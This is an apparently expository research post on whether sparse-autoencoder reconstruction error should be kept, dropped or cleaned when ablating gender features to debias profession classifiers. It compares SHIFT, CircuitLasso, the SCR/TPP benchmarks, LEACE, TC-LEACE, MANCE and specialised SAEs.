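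3. Judge each feature by hand, using the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is absent. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession. One of these responds to female words in biographies of women and promotes "husband" and "née". A feature for words such as "RN" and "nurse" was relevant, so they kept it.
4. Set the 55 irrelevant features to zero while the model runs.
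5. Optionally, fit the logistic regression again on the ambiguous set, using activations from the edited model.

The method requires features that people can understand, but no labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. Human raters gave the 30 most influential features in this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for neurons.

The paper describes step 4 only as ablating features, but it treats features and errors as separate nodes, which implies that the errors stay. The results also suggest that they stay. Replacing the residual stream of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction at a single layer raises the cross-entropy by 0.24 to 0.58, and the 55 features come from many places in the model, so dropping the errors at all those places would probably have damaged the classifier more than the results show. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding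 to Gemma 9B* reports that dropping the errors of many SAEs nearly destroys the model's performance, but keeping them lets through information that no feature encodes.

### What the gender score measures

The first three columns of the table give published accuracies on the balanced set, in percent. The gender score counts "professor" as "male" and "nurse" as "female". The worst-group score is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. The last two columns are calculated from the first two. "Typical" biographies are of male professors and female nurses, and "reversed" ones are of female professors and male nurses.

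| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Typical | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
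| Oracle, trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

The calculation is short. Let a be the profession accuracy on typical biographies and r the profession accuracy on reversed ones. A wrong profession on a reversed biography counts as the right gender, so

profession score = (a + r) ÷ 2

gender score = (a + 1 − r) ÷ 2 = ½ + (a − r) ÷ 2

The gender score is therefore 50 percent plus half the gap between the two kinds of biography. The original classifier had a gap of about 75 percentage points. SHIFT reduced it to 8, and retraining reduced it to 4.

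Using gender labels to choose the features did not shrink the gap further, so human judgement probably did not limit SHIFT. The remaining gap could come from features outside the circuit, from the reconstruction errors, or from uneven damage to the profession signal.

The gender score does not measure leakage, because a classifier can score near 50 percent even when the activations contain a great deal of information about gender. The original classifier's answers matched gender 87.4 percent of the time, so its activations clearly reveal gender. The oracle received the same unedited activations but scored 49.4 percent. Gender does not help to predict profession on the balanced set, so the oracle learned not to use it.

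The gender score in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) appears to measure how much the classifier uses gender, as it does in Marks and colleagues, although the paper describes it as how predictable gender is from the classifier's representation. The paper's SHIFT figures for Pythia-70M are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, and its oracles also score about 50 on unedited activations.

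### Could retraining pick up gender from the error?

Retraining comes closer to a leakage test. In the ambiguous set, the label matches both gender and profession, so the new classifier can use any gender information that the ablation left behind, including in the errors. Training on these biographies produced a classifier that relied mostly on gender before the ablation and almost entirely on profession after it. Any remaining gender information must therefore have been harder to learn from than profession.

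Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment on two larger models and compared SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso. Each cell below gives the score after ablation, followed by the score after both ablation and retraining.

| Model | Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | SHIFT | 88.5 → 93.1 | 54.0 → 52.0 | 76.0 → 89.0 |
| Pythia-70M | CircuitLasso | 90.5 → 94.2 | 50.1 → 50.6 | 75.8 → 88.7 |
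| Gemma-2-2B | SHIFT | 72.8 → 94.2 | 51.6 → 52.4 | 43.7 → 92.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CircuitLasso | 77.5 → 95.1 | 50.7 → 52.8 | 50.5 → 92.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SHIFT | 77.1 → 96.0 | 52.8 → 51.3 | 67.9 → 90.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CircuitLasso | 81.5 → 96.9 | 50.3 → 50.5 | 69.8 → 91.5 |

The Gemma models are a harder test of retraining. On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT alone left the classifier with a profession accuracy of only 72.8 percent, so retraining had a lot of accuracy to recover. Retraining raised profession accuracy on the balanced set by 21 points and the gender score by less than 1, even though the classifier could have recovered accuracy on the ambiguous set by using gender.

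These numbers argue against a large usable gender signal in the errors, but they can't rule out a small one. Suppose that one entry of the edited activation contains profession, coded p = ±1, and another contains 0.1z + n, where z is gender, also coded ±1, and n is noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Marks and colleagues train with AdamW, which at first changes all the weights by similar amounts. With equal weights, the classifier's score is

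p + 0.1z + n

The sign of this score practically always agrees with p, so the classifier would get every profession right and its gender score would be 50 percent. A new probe trained to predict gender from the second entry would be right 97.7 percent of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

### A classifier that never receives the error

CircuitLasso trains a linear classifier directly on SAE feature values, so the error never reaches the classifier. The inputs are the features at one layer, averaged over the tokens of a biography, and a penalty pushes most of the classifier's weights towards zero. A person then looks through the features with the largest weights and sets the gender-related features to zero. SHIFT instead turns the edited features back into an activation.

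If the errors supplied much usable gender information, we would expect SHIFT after retraining to have higher gender scores than CircuitLasso. The scores on the three models are 52.0, 52.4 and 51.3 for SHIFT and 50.6, 52.8 and 50.5 for CircuitLasso. SHIFT scores higher on two models and lower on one, by at most 1.4 points.

Before retraining, the gender score on Pythia-70M is 54.0 with SHIFT and 50.1 with CircuitLasso. This difference is consistent with a small contribution from the errors, but the methods differ in too many other ways to tell. They use different classifiers, edit different places in the model and remove different features (49 with SHIFT and 41 with CircuitLasso in this comparison). Yin and colleagues present CircuitLasso mainly as a faster method. It took 37 seconds on Pythia-70M, compared with 258 for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent interpreting features.

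They did exclude the errors from SHIFT in a separate experiment, which tested how well circuits explain GPT-2 small's judgements of whether sentences are grammatical. The two methods performed about equally well. That experiment did not remove an attribute, so it provides little evidence about leakage.

### An easy test for the error

The biographies may be an unusually easy case. The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that most of the gender signal comes from a few words. Ten of the 55 ablated features are at the embedding, which represents each token before any layer has processed it. Ablating only these ten gave 85.6 percent profession accuracy and 72.3 percent worst-group accuracy. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84 percent and 58.5 percent.

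Debiasing the classifier doesn't even require SAEs. In the post's experiment, a layer 1 probe trained on biographies with pronouns and gendered titles deleted reached a profession accuracy of 93.7 percent and a worst-group accuracy of 89.2 percent, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. A probe on layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, reached only 86.5 percent. The post concludes that the dataset is too simple to validate SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method.

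The same objection applies to conclusions about the error. Words such as "she" are common, so an SAE has many examples from which to learn to represent them well. An attribute that depends on the meaning of whole passages could leave much more in the error, and we could not tell this from SHIFT's success on gender.

The embedding can also retain gender information that the classifier hardly uses. In Pythia-70M, "she" has the same embedding every time it occurs, so its reconstruction error is also the same. After the ablation, "she" and "he" become indistinguishable only if their remaining features and errors add up to exactly the same vector, which is very unlikely for an imperfect SAE. A sufficiently sensitive probe could therefore still tell the two words apart, even though the classifier made far less use of gender. Deleting the words would remove this difference, but De-Arteaga and colleagues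 found that the rest of a biography still contains information about gender.

### Automated versions of SHIFT

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a score for comparing SAEs, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). In its simplest form, it replaces the human judge with a formula. Someone trains a linear probe with weights w to predict gender, and then calculates for each feature

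attribution = (w · vᵢ) × (average fᵢ for women − average fᵢ for men)

A feature's attribution is its contribution to the difference between the probe's average scores for women and men. The method ablates the N features with the largest attributions, whether positive or negative. Another version also uses a language model to check that the chosen features are relevant, and the two versions give similar scores (a correlation of 0.81 on Gemma-2-2B).

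The error makes a contribution of the same kind:

w · (average error for women − average error for men)

Adding this term to the attributions of all the features gives the whole difference in average scores. Karvonen and colleagues rank only the features, but calculating this term too would take little compute and would estimate how much the probe relies on the error.

SCR then measures how much of the lost profession accuracy the ablation restores, without retraining the biased classifier:

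SCR = (accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) ÷ (oracle accuracy − biased accuracy)

A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 means the classifier matches the oracle. The original SHIFT result on Pythia-70M corresponds to (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

The table gives the accuracies for the most successful SAE in each case, in percent.

| Model and professions | Profession, before → after | Gender, before → after |
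|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | 72 → 91 | 77 → 52 |
| Pythia-70M, architect and journalist | 63 → 88 | 86 → 53 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | 86 → 65 | 64 → 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | 80 → 55 | 69 → 94 |

On Gemma-2-2B the biased classifiers relied more on profession than on gender, so Karvonen and colleagues treated profession as the unwanted signal and removed it. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs did better than standard SAEs on this model, and scored best with 20 to 100 active features. On Pythia-70M, a single TopK SAE at the layer the classifier reads reached 90 percent profession accuracy, compared with 88 percent for the 16 standard SAEs of the original SHIFT setup.

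SCR needs a dataset with two correlated labels. A second score from the same paper, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), needs only several classes, such as different professions. It trains one probe per class, ablates the features with the highest attributions for one class at a time, and compares the effects. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* defines it as

TPP = average accuracy drop of the targeted probes − average accuracy drop of the other probes

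If ablating the nurse features lowered the nurse probe's accuracy by 30 points and the other probes' by 1 point, the nurse class would contribute 0.29. A high score means the SAE keeps the classes in separate features.

*SAEBench*, first released by Karvonen and colleagues in December 2024, includes both scores and keeps the error when calculating SCR. The earlier paper applies the classifier directly to the SAE's output but doesn't specify whether that output includes the error.

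The choice can reverse a result. For a linear classifier with weights w, dropping the error changes the score of each biography by exactly −w · e(x). Suppose a biased classifier's score is p + 1.5z, so its answers always follow gender. One SAE puts 1.3z of this in its gender features and 0.2z in the error. A worse SAE puts 0.3z in the features and 1.2z in the error. Ablating the gender features then gives:

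| | Error kept | Error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Better SAE | p + 0.2z (SCR = 1) | p (SCR = 1) |
| Worse SAE | p + 1.2z (SCR = 0) | p (SCR = 1) |

If the error is dropped, the worse SAE gets a perfect score because it fails to reconstruct gender. Keeping the error reveals that failure only if the gender information left in it is large enough to change the classifier's predictions. The better SAE still scores 1 even though 0.2z remains. In real SAEs, the error may also contain information about profession, so dropping it could lower the score.

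TPP should be less sensitive to whether the error is kept. Dropping the error may make every probe less accurate, but the subtraction cancels any part of this loss that is equal across probes. But if an SAE leaves much of the information about a class in the error, keeping the error will lower the SAE's TPP score, because the targeted probe will lose less accuracy.

Neither SCR nor TPP ranks SAEs reliably. Karvonen and colleagues noticed in 2024 that a randomly initialised SAE did relatively well on TPP when no language model checked the features. It had about 9,000 features active at once, far more than the activation's 2,304 entries. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin's audit of *SAEBench*, tested whether the benchmark's scores stay stable when the random seed changes, track the ground truth on synthetic SAEs and distinguish different stages of training.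 At their standard settings, SCR and TPP each failed more than one of these tests, and Chanin recommends against using them to evaluate SAEs. A slightly higher SCR score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE leaves less gender information in its error. The criticism does not undermine the much larger difference between the biased and debiased classifiers, which Yin and colleagues also found on the Gemma models.

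## Should the error be kept, dropped or cleaned?

Whether to keep, drop or clean the error depends on the purpose of the edit. Keeping it is best supported when the goal is to change what a classifier relies on. Making an attribute unreadable requires erasing it from the whole edited activation, and even then the only mathematical guarantee is that linear probes can't recover it. An explanation of how a model works should keep the error and show how much depends on it.

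### The options

The edited reconstruction, R(x), consists of the features that remain after the ablation plus the SAE's offset. The options differ in what the later layers receive.

| Option | Later layers receive | What it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the error | R(x) + e(x) | The ablated features | Attribute information in the error stays |
| Set the error to zero | R(x) | The ablated features and the whole error | Damage to the model; other features may still reveal the attribute |
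| Replace the error by its average | R(x) + ē | The ablated features and everything in the error that varies | Usually less damage, but the same leakage as with zero |
| Erase the attribute | r(R(x) + e(x)) | What linear probes can read | Needs attribute labels; nonlinear traces stay |
| Train a better SAE | R′(x) + e′(x) | More of the attribute, if the new features capture it | Extra training and no guarantee |

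Here ē is the average error over many texts, r is an edit fitted using attribute labels, and primes mark the new SAE.

Setting the error to zero and replacing it with its average leave the same information about gender, because the two results differ by a constant vector, which a new probe can absorb in its offset. The choice matters for any component that isn't retrained. For a fixed linear classifier with weights w, zeroing the error shifts the average score by −w·ē, where ē is the average error, and this could make the classifier label many nurses as professors. Using the average error avoids that shift. Kutsyk also found that, on verb agreement, zeroing did more damage than averaging unless later features were restored.

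Keeping the error makes adding a concept less dependent on the quality of the SAE. In a single test on an image generator, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* found that adding a concept's features worked equally well when the SAE's explained variance fell from 78 to 47 percent. Removing a concept depends more on the SAE's quality, because whatever a poor SAE misses stays in the activation.

### Subtracting features or projecting out gender

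Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two ways of removing gender from the image embeddings of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space. The usual SAE method, which they call "masked reconstruction", keeps the error, although the name suggests otherwise, because they define it as the original embedding minus the selected features' contributions.

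Their own method, Select-and-Project, uses the SAE only to find a direction. It selects 16 features related to gender and trains a classifier to predict gender from them. It then uses the classifier's weights to combine the features' encoder directions (the directions that the SAE uses to detect features) into a single vector v. The edit is

edited x = x − v (v·x) ÷ (v·v)

This removes everything along v, whether the SAE had put it in its features or in its error.

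In one test, Bărbălau and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for gender and hair colour. They measured fairness by comparing the gender mix of the top 500 retrieved images with that of the dataset, using KL divergence (0 means the mixes are identical). They measured accuracy by how well hair colour could still be predicted in the worst group, as an AUROC. The table shows the results for one set of 16 features.

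| Edit | Gender imbalance (KL) | Hair colour, worst group (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Subtract the features, keep the error | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Project out the features' encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Project out the single combined direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |

The single direction preserved hair colour almost perfectly, while subtracting the features left it barely above chance. Bărbălau and colleagues explain that the SAE has no pure "male" or "female" features, only mixtures such as "human and male". Subtracting these mixtures also removes what men and women have in common, including hair. The combined direction gives the male and female features opposite signs, so what they share cancels.

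The headline 3.2-fold improvement in fairness over conventional SAE use comes from comparing Select-and-Project with subtraction of a different set of features, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the removal method. That subtraction gave an imbalance of 0.260, worse than no edit. With the same features, subtraction gave a lower imbalance than the single direction (0.061 compared with 0.079). The lower figure may not mean subtraction works better, because a retrieval system too damaged to tell images apart would also return a nearly representative gender mix.

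On FairFace, a more balanced set of faces, subtraction reduced the imbalance from 0.130 to 0.057, and projecting out the encoder directions of the same features reduced it to 0.042. This dataset has no hair labels, so the test could not measure the damage.

These experiments show that editing the whole embedding directly can do less damage than subtracting SAE features. They don't test dropping the error. They also don't measure leakage, because a new probe might still recover the attribute even when retrieval results are balanced. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* found that gender can stay readable after one direction is removed.

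### Linear erasure

An edit stops every linear probe only if it makes the covariance between the activation and gender zero, so that women and men have the same average vector. *LEACE* proves that this condition is also sufficient. For a linear probe with a convex loss, replacing each person's vector with the average for their gender never raises the expected loss. If the two averages are equal, this replacement makes every vector the same, so the probe's output is constant. Therefore no linear probe can beat a constant guess on the original vectors.

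Many edits satisfy this condition. *LEACE* derives the one that changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance, among all edits consisting of a linear map and an offset. Let u be the vector to be cleaned, μ its mean, Σ its covariance matrix (assumed invertible) and c its covariance with gender. For a two-valued attribute the formula simplifies to

r(u) = u − c × [c·Σ⁻¹(u − μ)] ÷ [c·Σ⁻¹c]

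The vector c points from the average man to the average woman. The term c·Σ⁻¹(u − μ) is the best linear prediction of gender from u, apart from a constant. LEACE thus moves each vector along c in proportion to how strongly a linear probe predicts female or male.

The vector u has to be the whole edited activation, because covariances add:

Cov(R + e, z) = Cov(R, z) + Cov(e, z)

Erasing gender from the error alone sets the last term to zero but leaves the gender information in the remaining features. This can increase leakage. In the earlier example of an SAE that overshoots, the remaining features contain 0.4z and the error is −0.4z + n, so the edited activation is n, which contains no gender information. Applying LEACE to this one-dimensional error replaces it with its average, zero. The edited activation becomes 0.4z, from which a probe can predict gender perfectly.

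The order of the edits matters too. Suppose the activation is 2z + n, where z is the gender signal, and the gender features contribute 1.6z. Erasing gender first leaves n, and subtracting the original feature contributions then gives n − 1.6z, which puts gender back with the sign reversed. Erasure should therefore come last. If a classifier takes the average over a biography's tokens as input, the eraser should use those averages too.

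*LEACE* tested the method on the biographies, using embeddings from BERT, an older language model. Erasing gender lowered the accuracy of predicting professions from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased embeddings raised the gap to 0.158 and the accuracy to 78.1 percent. LEACE equalises the average embeddings of women and men over all biographies but not within each profession, so a new classifier can still treat female and male surgeons differently.

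### Why LEACE would fail on SHIFT's training data

LEACE needs examples in which gender and profession do not always coincide. The ambiguous set that Marks and colleagues built for SHIFT has none, so the gender labels and the profession labels are the same list of numbers, and

Cov(u, gender) = Cov(u, profession)

An eraser fitted to gender on this set is therefore identical to one fitted to profession. After erasure, professors and nurses have the same average vector, and a linear classifier trained on the set can learn only a constant prediction.

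It would not reliably remove gender from other people's biographies either. Suppose one entry of the activation is profession, p (+1 for nurse, −1 for professor), and another is gender, z (+1 for women, −1 for men), with equal independent noise on both. Since p = z on the ambiguous set, LEACE removes the sum p + z and leaves the difference p − z. Ignoring the noise, p − z is 0 for female nurses and male professors, +2 for male nurses and −2 for female professors. A probe could use this difference to predict gender with 75 percent accuracy on the balanced set.

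Feature ablation avoids this problem because a person can tell a feature for "she" from a feature for "nurse" even when the labels don't separate gender from profession. One could instead fit LEACE on biographies from other professions that include both women and men, but its guarantee would not apply to the biographies of professors and nurses.

### Partial overlap between gender and profession

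The difficulty remains even when the task label and the attribute are only correlated. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that, in this case, no edit can make the attribute linearly unreadable both overall and within each task group while preserving a linear signal for the task.

An invented example shows why. Suppose there are ten nurses, nine of them women, and ten professors, one of them a woman. A score of +1 for nurses and −1 for professors discloses nothing about gender beyond profession, but women average 0.8 and men −0.8. Linear erasure requires equal averages. The simplest way to get them is to subtract 0.8 from every woman's score and add 0.8 to every man's:

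| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Professors | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The averages now match, but among nurses the score predicts gender perfectly. Female nurses and male professors, who together make up 90 percent of the sample, are also now hard to tell apart if there is any noise.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* measured this effect on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the best available probes could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure.

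An ordinary leakage test would have missed this because the probes, without access to the diagnosis, detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.804, lower than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone.

The paper proposes TC-LEACE, which equalises the averages of the attribute groups within each task group. On the X-rays it raised the task AUROC to 0.865, with about the same leakage within diagnoses as LEACE (0.767). Across 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, the gain appeared mainly where the paired attributes were strongly associated, and it was not statistically significant over all pairs after correction for multiple tests. By design, TC-LEACE allows a probe to infer gender from profession. It also needs both women and men in each profession, so it would change nothing on SHIFT's ambiguous set, where gender does not vary within either profession.

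Separating an attribute from the task before erasing it can also reduce the harm to task performance. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) trained a transformation to do this and then applied existing erasure methods. This raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 points at comparable leakage, which suggests that much of the damage from erasure comes from overlap between the attribute and task signals.

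### Nonlinear traces and later layers

Even a perfect linear erasure leaves differences in spread or shape that nonlinear probes can detect. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, the linear method LEACE left 91.5 to 97.3 percent of the above-chance leakage within task groups on CelebA.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to remove these traces too. The strongest version of their method, MANCE++, first applies LEACE, then removes the two directions along which the spread differs most between the groups. Finally, it repeatedly trains a neural probe for the attribute and removes part of each activation along a direction that the probe relies on. It uses only directions in which similar real activations also vary, because edits in arbitrary directions might damage other information.

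They tested it on activations from 13 language models, with three attributes including gender in the biographies. After LEACE, a new nonlinear probe still beat a majority guess by 18 to 19 percentage points on average. MANCE++ reduced this to 1.6 points when it was allowed to lower accuracy on a second label by at most one point, and to about zero when it was allowed three. These averages leave out the cases where it exceeded the limit. For gender, where the second label was profession, the probe fell to chance on 3 of the 13 models with a one-point limit and on 12 with a five-point limit.

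Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that these are measurements, not guarantees. The probe that checked for leakage had 128 hidden units and trained for 200 steps, whereas the probe that guided the erasure had 512 units and trained for 800, so a stronger checking probe might find more leakage. Avitan and colleagues also appear to choose the best round of editing by the test scores they report, which would make the remaining leakage look smaller. MANCE takes about eight minutes to fit and apply, compared with a few seconds for LEACE, and every new activation requires a search for similar ones.

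*LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can keep every nonlinear probe from recovering the attribute without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

Later layers can also restore a property that an edit has removed. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent at one block of the model, and a new linear probe's R² fell from 0.903 to about zero. After the next attention layer, the property was almost as readable as without the erasure. That layer evidently rebuilt a linear signal from information that LEACE had left behind. Gender could return in the same way after feature ablation, but nobody appears to have measured how quickly.

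*LEACE* therefore proposes concept scrubbing, which erases an attribute at the input of every layer. Each eraser must be fitted to activations that the earlier erasers have already changed, because erasers fitted separately to the original model may fail when used together. Scrubbing parts of speech raised the prediction loss of Pythia-12B from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, while erasing random directions raised it only to 0.63. Scrubbing gender should raise the loss less, because parts of speech are basic to predicting text, but the experiment did not test this.

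### A better dictionary

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, instead use specialised SAEs to move more of the attribute from the error into features that can be ablated. For the biographies, they started from five examples, retrieved 8 million tokens of similar text from the Pile, and fine-tuned the existing Pythia-70M SAEs on it. They then used the fine-tuned SAEs in SHIFT.

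They report the following accuracies on the balanced set, in percent. The small SAEs have only the first 4,096 of the original 32,768 features.

| SAEs used in SHIFT | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Worst group, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| Small general | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Small specialised | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 | 88.5 |

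The gain in worst-group accuracy from 76.0 to 88.5 probably mixes the effect of the SAE with that of a different method for selecting features. Muhamed and colleagues describe using gender labels from the balanced set to choose features, and accuracy on a development set to choose how many. Yet their figures for the general SAEs are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement and no such labels. Their figures for neurons also match the earlier paper exactly, so it seems likely that they copied the baselines. After retraining, the difference is only half a point.

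The comparison between the small SAEs does not have this problem, because those results are new. Specialised training raised worst-group accuracy by 30 points, and by 31 after retraining. However, the experiment had no control in which the small general SAEs received the same amount of extra training on ordinary text, so some of the gain may come from repairing SAEs that had just lost seven eighths of their features.

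The small general SAEs also provide some of the best indirect evidence about the error. In a ReLU SAE, a feature's strength doesn't depend on the other features, so deleting a feature from the dictionary moves its contribution into the error. If Muhamed and colleagues kept the error, as SHIFT appears to do, the gender information in the deleted features still reached the classifier. The classifier's answers matched gender 68.2 percent of the time after SHIFT and 68.8 percent after retraining, compared with 54.0 and 52.0 percent for the full SAEs. This suggests that a classifier can use an attribute that an inadequate SAE leaves in the error. Gender features that stayed in the dictionary but weren't ablated could also have contributed to the higher match rates.

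Muhamed and colleagues state that the specialised SAEs explain more of what the error nodes had accounted for, but they give no figure for the change. They report that 908 features were active above a threshold, up from 602. This increase makes a smaller error plausible, but it does not show that the error contains less gender information.

None of this shows that SAEs remove attributes better than dedicated methods, either. Karvonen and colleagues likewise use removal tasks to compare SAEs with one another, not to improve on the best erasure methods.

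### Choosing by purpose

If the aim is to change what a classifier relies on, the evidence favours ablating the attribute's features, keeping the error, and retraining the classifier if possible. No success comparable to SHIFT's supports dropping the error, and doing so can damage the profession signal. If a large balanced dataset is available, training on it directly is simpler.

The edit has failed if the classifier is still clearly less accurate on reversed biographies (female professors and male nurses) than on typical ones in a small balanced test set. With 200 biographies of each kind, the difference has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the test can detect the 8-point gap that SHIFT left but probably not the 4-point gap that remained after retraining. If a gap remains, one can calculate how much the error contributes to the classifier's scores for women and men within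 each profession. A large contribution would be a reason to try a specialised SAE.

Neither keeping nor dropping the error guarantees that nobody can read the attribute. The best-supported choice for that purpose is to apply LEACE, after any feature ablation, to the final vector that other people will receive. TC-LEACE is more suitable when recipients are allowed to infer gender from profession but should learn nothing more. Both methods' guarantees cover only linear probes on the data used for fitting. Where nonlinear probes are a realistic threat, MANCE++ has the strongest results, but restricting access to the activations is safer than any of these edits.

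New linear and nonlinear probes would expose a failure if they were run on people whose biographies were not used in the fitting and scored both overall and within each profession. If a linear probe beats chance overall, LEACE has not generalized to new people. If only nonlinear probes succeed, the linear erasure worked but was not sufficient. When the model continues to run after the edit, the same tests should be repeated at the later layers.

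If the aim is to explain a circuit, the errors should stay in the graph as separate nodes. Erasing an attribute or substituting a reconstruction changes the model that the circuit is supposed to explain. A better SAE helps because it can turn part of an error node into interpretable features.

Researchers can test such an explanation by replacing the error nodes with their averages and measuring faithfulness again. A sharp fall, such as the drop to 13 percent in Gemma 2 2B, means the named features alone do not account for the behaviour. If swapping the errors between "she" and "he" versions of a biography also changes the model's prediction, the part the features miss includes gender information.
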